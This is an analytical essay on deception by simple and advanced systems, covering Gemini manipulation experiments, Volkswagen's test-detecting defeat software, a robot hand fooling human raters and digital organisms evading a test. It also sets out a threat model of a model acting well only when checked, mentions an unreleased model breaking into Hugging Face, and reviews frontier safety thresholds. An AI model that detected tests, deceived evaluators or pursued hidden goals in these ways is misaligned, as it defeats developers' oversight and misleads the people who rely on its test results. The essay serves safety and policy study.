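Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main reason is that an earlier study, with Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between chatbots and human campaign material. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares separate experiments, and the new ones tested only strong models. Testing old and new models from the same company on the same participants would give better evidence. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones, so these results don't rule out a faster rise in persuasiveness since then.

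### Cards, conversations and manipulation

Google DeepMind compared a strong model with a set of cards, which is much weaker than ELIZA. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over cards with arguments for one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly had the goal of steering them towards one option.

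In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

They also measured what people did afterwards. Participants could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus, stake a bonus on their chosen investment or spend it on a trial of the supplement. They could also ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. This goes beyond most persuasion research, although the sums were a few dollars at most.

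The model did best on investments, where talking to it changed more people's minds than reading the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, it changed more opinions and won more signatures than the cards, but did not significantly increase donations. On supplements, it affected neither of the two actions measured. The conversations beat the cards on two of the six measures of behaviour overall, and their effect on behaviour was less consistent than their effect on stated opinions.

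In the health studies, when the leading model had no instruction to manipulate, it was less successful than the cards at strengthening a view that participants already leaned towards. The cards presented their arguments as invented reviews by members of a focus group, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this format made them unusually appealing. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

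Telling the model to manipulate people changed its behaviour much more than it changed people's responses. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had been told to use them, and 8.8% when it had not. Opinions and petition signatures did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the investment conversations, the instruction helped to strengthen people's existing views but did not make them more likely to switch sides or stake their money. It did help to change people's minds about supplements.

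People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a single figure for how manipulative a model is would mean little. Google uses these studies to test its models against the manipulation threshold in its safety framework. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

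The design of the studies is one reason for that caution. The researchers invented all the charities, investment funds and supplements, and introduced them in a few screens of fixed text. They did not let participants leave the browser window, to stop them from discovering that these were invented. Someone who gets the same pitch at home can look up the charity.

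## Deceiving inspectors and testers with simple means

The victims in the earlier cases mostly had no duty to check what anyone told them. Inspectors do, and they have measuring instruments and the power to withhold approval. Yet from 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test but broke its limits on the road. The company admitted this in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2017. Away from the test, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. (The EPA is the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates car exhaust in the United States.)

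The software that recognised the test did little more than compare a few readings with stored limits.

### A test with a published timetable

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate for every model it sells in the United States, which requires submitting results from a standard test. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American test lasts 31 minutes, covers 11 miles and averages 21 miles an hour. The schedule is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, so carmakers also know exactly what their cars will have to do.

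In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realised that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Feeding exhaust back into the engine, for instance, reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which puts more load on the soot filter. Engineers therefore wrote software that ran the full emission controls only during a test. Some of them objected, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

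Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, a technical analysis from 2017, reconstructed the software from the engine computer's code and documentation. In outline, it worked like this:

1. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test might be under way, provided that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. Almost every ordinary journey meets these conditions too.
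2. It kept track of how long the car had been moving and how far it had gone.
3. It compared these two figures with as many as ten stored profiles. Each profile set a lowest and a highest distance for every moment, and several of them followed published tests closely.
4. Once the car strayed outside a profile's limits, that profile dropped out for the rest of the journey. For three of the profiles, turning the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second had the same effect, because nobody needs to steer on rollers.
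5. When no profile remained, the software switched to its road settings, which changed the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust going back into the engine.

The documentation calls the result of all this the "acoustic condition", as if it had to do with noise.

The rule could be crude because only mistaking a test for ordinary driving would expose the company. When the software mistook ordinary driving for a test, the car just ran cleanly for longer. But in 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They had the cars start in road mode instead and activated the steering-wheel check to recognize tests more precisely. Volkswagen released the change in 2014 as a software update, which its employees described to owners and regulators as an improvement.

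Other manufacturers used simpler methods. Contag and colleagues recount that from 1991 to 1995 General Motors used the air conditioning in its Cadillacs to tell when a car was not being tested. Emissions tests took place with the air conditioning off, so when it was on, the engine switched to a richer fuel mixture that cured a stalling problem but exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. They also found a timer in the Fiat 500X. After 1,600 seconds, or just under 27 minutes, when most standard tests are over, the car cleaned out its nitrogen oxide trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had stated in 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and arguably a timer does not detect one.

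To see how widely Volkswagen had used its version, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for stored profiles matching known tests. It analysed 924 copies, spanning eight years and more than a dozen models, and found a potential defeat device, as US law calls such a mechanism, in 406 of them. At least one profile was active in 333. Some copies came from hobbyists who modify their engines and others from Volkswagen's service for repair shops, so we can't infer from these counts what proportion of the company's cars cheated.

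In all three companies' cars, the deception depended mostly on the engineers' abilities. They knew what the inspectors would measure, chose the signals that distinguished a test from normal driving, and decided what the car should do in each case. Contag and colleagues call Volkswagen's device arguably the most complex in automotive history, but even it could not have recognized a new test until someone added another profile.

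### Three cars on the road

Regulators knew that carmakers might cheat, because the EPA had repeatedly caught manufacturers using defeat devices since the 1970s. But they ran the same driving schedule in every test, whereas a suspicious judge in a Turing test can ask anything. They also relied on manufacturers to describe their own emission controls and sign a statement that these complied with the law.

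The evidence against Volkswagen came from measuring its cars' exhaust on the road instead of in the official test. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

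Both Volkswagens met the limit easily on the California regulator's rollers. Driving conditions alone could not easily explain their higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, one of the two averaged six times the limit, although it stayed within the limit on some level stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

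After tests of three cars raised doubts about Volkswagen's emissions, the California Air Resources Board asked the company increasingly specific questions and ran further tests. Volkswagen formed a task force to prepare the replies, which blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes more than 18 months of these exchanges. In August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the regulator, but an employee ignored it and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

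The EPA's formal notice followed on 18 September 2015 and covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA did not cite the larger engines until a few weeks later. In March 2015, California's regulator had specifically asked about those engines, and employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had said they did not have the same problem. California approved the new models the next day.

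The software was only part of the deception. It could get a car through a fixed test, but it did not help employees during the 18 months of questions, when they had to invent explanations that fitted each new measurement. Nobody asked such questions for most of the period from 2009 to 2014.

### The robot hand

Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive. A simulated robot hand fooled the people who were judging it without anyone having planned it.

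In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on tasks that are easier to judge than to define. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program learns to predict which behaviour people will prefer. The system then practises, and an automatic procedure strengthens the behaviour that the second program scores highly.

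In one task, the hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters saw a flat picture, in which depth is hard to judge, and they approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could see how far away things were.

A system in training tries many movements more or less at random, and some of them would have put the hand in front of the object. If raters preferred those clips, training made the movement more common. The software did not need to represent a rater, a camera or the difference between holding an object and covering it. The raters' mistake helped shape the behaviour, so training tended to produce behaviour whose faults they could not see.

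The case doesn't fit neatly with the idea that deception serves the deceiver's goals. The hand had no goal beyond a score the researchers had given it, and it misled the people running the experiment. Park and colleagues, whose survey of AI deception sets intention aside, still count it as an example. For a developer, the label matters less than the fact that human approval had stopped measuring what it was supposed to.

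The raters are also a weaker test than the emissions inspectors of whether expertise protects against deception. They judged brief clips and could not walk round the object or ask for another view. A second camera would probably have exposed the trick at once.

### Digital organisms that stopped replicating

The second case of unplanned deception comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand accounts from researchers who run evolution inside computers. A digital organism is a small program that copies itself. The copies contain random changes, or mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so they evolve without anyone having to specify a target.

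Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant into a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. It deleted any mutant faster than its parent. This should have kept the average speed level, but after staying level for a while, it began to rise.

Ofria eventually found the reason. The organisms received numbers as inputs, and in the test environment these were always the same. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They looked harmless in the test, so the system returned them to the population, where they replicated quickly.

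Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, and some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by taking his measurements where the behaviour mattered, as the West Virginia researchers had. He measured replication in the main population, followed each family line, and removed any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

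No organism had to know anything about the test. The test deleted every fast replicator it detected, which left those that happened to stop replicating when they received the familiar numbers. The ability came from selection, which kept such useful accidents over many generations.

This is one anecdote, and Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can show that such things happen but not how often. The organism that passed the test was a short program, but the process that produced it was less simple, because it searched through a great many variants. A longer or better search might find more elaborate ways to pass a test, so the risk can increase with the power of the training process even if each system remains simple.

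### An AI system that deceives its developers

Some AI researchers worry about a more ambitious kind of deception, in which the system works out the plan itself. A language model might pick up a goal during training that its developers did not intend. It might then infer that they would retrain it if they noticed, and so behave as they wish whenever they seem to be checking and pursue its own goal later.

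Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a capability threshold for this danger, separate from its threshold for manipulating the public. This threshold, called the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, defines situational awareness as the ability to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and stealth as the ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches the level when its instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how to achieve an end) gives it enough of both that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards.

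Google's wording supplies most of the usual list of requirements. A further one is consistency, since developers can question a model in many ways and compare its answers. The simple cases lacked nearly all of these:

| Requirement | Volkswagen's software | Robot hand | Digital organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a test from ordinary use | yes, by time, distance and steering | not needed | yes, by the repeated inputs |
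| Understanding what the test is for | no, the engineers did | no | no |
| A goal that the deception serves | no, the company had one | no, only a score | no, but selection favoured fast replication |
| Consistent answers to new questions | no, employees gave them | no | no, but some descendants passed a changed test |

Volkswagen's engine computer from 2009 comes close to meeting Google's two definitions. It used details of its setting, and for years it got cars past a basic form of oversight. But the first definition requires a system to "discover and use" such details, and Volkswagen's engineers had discovered them for the computer. In Ofria's experiment, the discovery came about through selection. A model with situational awareness would have to work out for itself which details of an unfamiliar situation matter, and that takes a good deal of capability.

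It is harder to say how much the goal of deceiving matters. A system without that goal has no reason to look for new ways to deceive when the old one stops working, which limits the damage it can do. But the organisms and the robot hand had no such goal and still produced false results. So a developer who was certain that a model had no hidden aims still could not conclude from this that its test results were accurate.

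The need for consistency is probably the biggest difference between the simple cases and the feared one, in which a model deceives its developers. Volkswagen's story had to survive increasingly detailed questions, and keeping it going took a task force, several supervisors and a script. A model would have to both cheat the tests, as the engine software did, and keep its story consistent, as the task force did. This would be harder for the model in one respect. Volkswagen's employees could meet to agree on their answers, but developers can put the same question to a thousand separate copies of a model that have no chance to do so.

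Developers gain this advantage only if they ask questions. Officials with the expertise to catch Volkswagen certified its cars year after year, and the company had to defend its story only after outsiders published emissions figures that didn't fit it. A model would need to be much less consistent to deceive developers who always ran the same tests than to deceive developers who kept inventing new ones.

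### What happens below the threshold

Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level marks possible harm that is significant but not severe, and Google gives no test score at which a model reaches it. When a model does reach it, Google says it will periodically assess the remaining risk based on the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's defences. The assessment includes important uses inside Google, such as building security systems, because a model could do harm there before any public release. If the risk is too high, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It may also accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

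A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. This makes sense for deliberate deception, since something as simple as a digital organism won't plan against its developers.

Tests help to decide which models are below the threshold, but the simple cases show that a test can mislead even when the system taking it does no planning. If developers repeatedly train a model to do well on similar tests, the training may favour good behaviour on that kind of test and leave other behaviour much as it was. The model would not need to understand why it behaved differently. Its scores would be wrong for the same reason Ofria's measurements were, and they might be wrong about the abilities the threshold is meant to detect.

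Google supplements test scores with expert judgement, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Monitoring is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road, but it comes late. Regulators found out about Volkswagen's cheating after customers had been driving its diesels for five years, and a much shorter delay could be too long for a model with dangerous abilities.

Inspecting a system from the inside might avoid the delay. Contag and colleagues' program typically examined a copy of the engine software in less than two minutes, far less than a test on rollers takes. It worked because someone had written the deception as explicit rules, including distance limits that matched published tests. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour as rules, so there are no such limits to look for. Even in cars, the program would miss Fiat's simpler device, a timer, because it searches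 for profiles that match a test.

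## Capability thresholds for persuasion and manipulation

Google's stealth level concerns models that might deceive the company that built them. AI companies have also written thresholds for models that might manipulate the public, but they have never agreed whether these belong in their safety rules. OpenAI introduced one in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and partly returned to the subject in 2026.

The rules appear in documents called frontier safety policies. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published such a policy.

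### From a test result to a safeguard

Google uses roughly this procedure for the risk that people will misuse a model:

1. Staff identify the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Those abilities define a "critical capability level".
2. They test models for these abilities, with extra tools and computing time where appropriate, so that the results come closer to what a determined user could achieve.
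3. They set an alert threshold short of the level itself. A model that reaches it gets a closer examination.
4. If a model reaches the level, Google protects it against theft and adds safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts and verifying users' identities.
5. Before a public release, staff must make a detailed case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body inside the company must agree.

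Capability thresholds can have expensive consequences for developers. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools. Such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold.

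OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion that could trigger anything similar, although it used to.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the framework that OpenAI (2023) published as a beta version. The category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. It had four levels:

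| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Why it matters, in OpenAI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Low | like a low-quality article | very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | like typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | it would significantly help biased journalism, election campaigns and typical scams |
| High | like a "country-wide change agent" | it could dramatically affect elections |
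| Critical | enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | it would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model rated Medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one rated High or lower.

OpenAI justified the levels mainly by cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a person a lot of effort, but a model could produce any content up to its own level for almost nothing. OpenAI compared a Medium model to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". Its framework still allowed it to release Medium models, and in 2024 it gave GPT-4o that rating. So when workers in scam compounds began pasting victims' messages into ChatGPT, they were using it much as OpenAI had predicted, at a capability level it had chosen to permit.

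The higher levels were much harder to apply. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent" or explain how to measure its effect. The Critical level was also far beyond anything researchers have observed. The most persuasive combination of methods in the British experiments would have moved opinion by an estimated 16 points on a 100-point scale, and it is much easier to get people to agree a little more with a policy than to get them to act against their own interest, as the Critical level required.

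### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, kept thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It removed persuasion. A risk now had to meet five conditions:

- **Plausible:** there is a way for the AI's ability to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
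- **Net new:** nobody could have achieved the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria in its definition of severe harm, but did not go through them one by one. Fraud would probably not meet the severity condition. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $20.9 billion, and at that rate losses would take nearly ten years to reach even $200 billion. The harm from political manipulation has no obvious dollar value, but it might fail the last condition, because manipulation usually works slowly and voters can change their minds at the next election, unless the winner of the manipulated election stops holding elections.

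OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws requiring labels that record where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would replace the persuasion category internally with limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the latest version of the Model Spec is built around five values, including honesty and support for human agency.

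Values of this kind do not need a threshold, but a model has to keep to them even when a user wants something else. Older OpenAI models denied being AI after a short instruction to stay in character, though newer ones may do better.

Several critics objected to the change. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other research institutes, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it.

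An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought the decision was reasonable. He said manipulation is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Etzioni's objection is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion, but it justifies a threshold only if greater persuasive power leads to much greater harm. Radsch's point would have been a problem for the old framework too, because a model that persuades the average adult no better than an op-ed would have passed with a Medium rating, even though it could still be dangerous to a lonely teenager.

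The new version also removed the Low and Medium levels for every risk. For persuasion, Medium had described ordinary scams. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the change, concedes that the two levels may have had no practical function but argues that they helped people think about what different models could do.

### Google's exploratory level

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can consistently bring about large changes in what they believe and do in certain "high stakes contexts", and if severe additional harm is a reasonable thing to expect as a result. A footnote defines "additional" as "relative to a baseline without generative AI".

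Requiring interactions narrows the level considerably. The level covers a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous investment but, on an ordinary reading, not a model that writes 100,000 fake letters to a regulator, because the officials who read them never interact with the model.

Google kept the level in version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, but labelled it "exploratory" and warned that it might change substantially. The framework doesn't quantify how large a change in belief would count or list the high-stakes contexts. Google recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could help with biological weapons. It doesn't think more expensive security is justified, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

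Version 3.1 also introduced lower levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for weapons and for stealth, but not for manipulation. A model that made fraud significantly but not severely worse would therefore reach no level.

Google told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Its studies with human participants, which compared Gemini 3 Pro with printed arguments, are much more informative than a test without people. But a company that has set no numerical threshold in advance has a lot of room to decide what the results mean. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, argues that the framework as a whole relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders, and could do more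 to justify the levels it uses.

### The EU code, OpenAI and Anthropic

European regulation has given companies a reason to address manipulation even if they don't want a threshold for it. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. In April, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft made testing for threats to democracy voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn reported. The final code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

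The code defines manipulation more broadly than Google does, as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. But these duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that matched GPT-4o's persuasiveness with help from a stronger one, was trained with less than a tenth of that.

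In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to the code and to a new Californian law. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI describes three tiers of model capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It prefers to monitor how people use its models after release because it thinks tests before release are less suited to this risk.

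The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Losses from scams easily exceed $1 billion a year, but thousands of separate frauds would not obviously count as one incident.

Monitoring has an advantage over a capability threshold because it can catch crude operations as well as sophisticated ones. However, a company can monitor only its own services, and the friendly early messages of a romance scam contain little that its filters can detect.

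OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the announced changes concern cyberattacks, monitoring and alignment, and would not restore persuasion as a category.

Anthropic took a third position in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Its terms of use prohibit fraud and influence operations. Like OpenAI, it has since published a separate document on its legal obligations in California and the EU. As a signatory of the EU code, it must assess harmful manipulation even though its own policy set no threshold for it.

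Google, Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than their documents suggest. All three think the measurement of dangerous persuasion is immature. Google responded by writing a provisional threshold, Anthropic waited, and OpenAI came to rely mainly on monitoring.

### The argument from history

The long record of successful deception by simple systems suggests a more basic objection to such thresholds:

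1. Systems with almost no capability have deceived people on a very large scale.
2. A capability threshold reduces harm only if the harm begins near the threshold.
3. Thresholds for persuasion therefore miss most of the harm from mass deception.

Deception at scale has succeeded with little machine capability, but some operations also relied heavily on human capability. When software did nearly all the work, it usually obtained something small, such as an accepted friend request or a first purchase of credits on a dating site. People usually wrote the messages in frauds where victims lost their savings over weeks of conversation. If a model can replace those people, its capability will begin to matter for some of the most expensive frauds.

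The premise about where harm begins is too strong, because a threshold's usefulness depends on whether harm rises steeply near it. Suppose weak systems cause $10 billion of harm a year, and that harm would jump to $100 billion once models reached a certain ability. A threshold just below that level could prevent up to $90 billion a year, even though the harm had begun decades earlier. So far, experiments on political persuasion have found gradual gains, with no obvious place to draw a line. This supports the objection, but the experiments measured opinions rather than losses, and stronger models have appeared since.

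The conclusion also goes further than the historical evidence supports. Until a few years ago, no program could hold a long and convincing conversation, so every mass deception by software had to use simple software. These cases show how much harm is possible below a capability threshold, but not how much more there would be above it.

### Added harm and the choice of baseline

Defenders can answer that thresholds are meant to address marginal uplift rather than all deception. Marginal uplift is the harm a new tool makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. If fraud would cost $20 billion a year without language models and $24 billion with them, an AI company can fairly be held responsible for only the $4 billion difference. Google's footnote and OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 both reflect this reasoning.

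This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds target the wrong thing, but it depends on knowing the uplift, which for fraud can't be determined from the FBI's figures.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model adds $1 billion to the annual cost of fraud. Together, the models add $10 billion compared with a world without generative AI. But if each company compares its model only with those already on sale, it finds an increase of just $1 billion and can regard its own contribution as minor.

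Google defines its level relative to a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other companies' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This reasoning is sound for one company, since a fraudster it turns away can use another company's model, but if every company reasons this way, fraudsters will always have a model they can use.

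### Deceptions that no script could manage

Another defence of capability thresholds is that the worst deceptions may require abilities that no simple system has. Examples include persuading a laboratory worker to hand over a dangerous virus, or convincing a general that an attack is under way. People in such positions ask questions, consult colleagues and check documents. Scripts have succeeded mainly where nobody did this. Volkswagen's software, for instance, was no help once regulators began asking questions.

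Simple deceptions can occasionally cause enormous damage. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false one-sentence report of explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the report. A deception that survived those denials would have been far more dangerous, but sustaining it would have required much more than one post.

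This is the best argument for having a threshold, but it makes the threshold hard to use. Testers can find out whether a model is dangerous at hacking by giving it well-protected software to break into, but they cannot ethically test whether it could persuade volunteers to ruin themselves or betray their country. Participants in Google's studies risked a few dollars on invented investments. A company may therefore be right that a certain level of manipulation would be catastrophic and still not know when its model has reached that level.

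Humans can already deceive well-guarded people, as spies and con artists do. A model with the same skill could also approach thousands of such people at once, without accomplices who might talk.

### Cheaper deception

Deception can also become more harmful without becoming more convincing. Suppose a fraudster has $1 million to spend. Human workers cost him $5 per conversation and succeed 2% of the time, so he can afford 200,000 conversations and deceives 4,000 people. A model costs five cents per conversation and succeeds only 1% of the time. With the same money he can afford 20 million conversations and deceives 200,000 people, or fifty times as many.

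A test of effectiveness would rate the model as half as dangerous as the workers. The figures are invented, and the fraudster would struggle to find 20 million people willing to talk to him, but the direction of the error does not depend on the exact numbers. Herley's model supports the same conclusion, since cheaper conversations make it profitable to pursue nearly all potential victims instead of a few.

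Lower costs weaken the case for thresholds, but they also undermine the claim that AI adds little to older methods. They are a reason to measure what a successful deception costs, including accounts and payment channels, as well as how persuasive each conversation is. OpenAI came close to this in 2023, when it defined persuasive capability by the level of human content that a model could turn into a cheap commodity. The requirement that a risk be "net new" also allows for lower costs, but many small frauds would still have to count as severe and as either immediate or impossible to remedy.

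### Rules that apply at any level of capability

Some laws depend on what a deceiver does or what happens to the victim, and little on how sophisticated the software is. US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Broadly, the FTC has to show that a company's claims or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. This standard allowed it to act against the dating sites, even though their bots were very simple. However, the penalties were small, and the law works best against companies with a known address and money to pay.

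A 2018 California law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated, so an account that sends greetings from a fixed list counts as much as one run by a language model.

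The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty began to apply in August 2026, so there is no good evidence yet of its effect. It depends on capability more than it appears to, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably exempts a chatbot like ELIZA.

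Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into transferring money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank share the cost. Customers can lose the refund if they were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable.

The table applies an ordinary reading of these rules to two of the earlier cases, as if the rules had been in force at the time and place:

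| Rule | Ashley Madison's scripted bots | Scam workers who paste in ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | covered | covered, but the workers are out of reach |
| California's bot law | covered | probably not, because a person sends each message |
| EU disclosure duty | probably not, because the bots followed fixed rules | probably not, because the victim is dealing with a worker |
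| UK refunds | not covered if the man paid by card | covered for transfers within the UK to somebody else's account |

Disclosure can have a large effect. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as well as proficient staff when it did not identify itself. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. But that company was willing to disclose, and a criminal already breaking fraud laws has little reason to obey a disclosure law. There has been little visible enforcement of California's disclosure law.

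The British rule gives banks a financial reason to question unusual payments and close fraudsters' accounts, so it does not rely on the deceiver's cooperation. It applies whether a script, a model or a trafficked worker wrote the messages. It does not cover transfers abroad or to an account the victim controls. This excludes many cryptocurrency scams, in which victims first move money into their own trading account.

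Early figures showed that firms returned well over four-fifths of the money in eligible claims, but they don't measure how many people fraudsters deceived. The number of cases fell by about a fifth in 2024, but the rule began more than nine months into that year.
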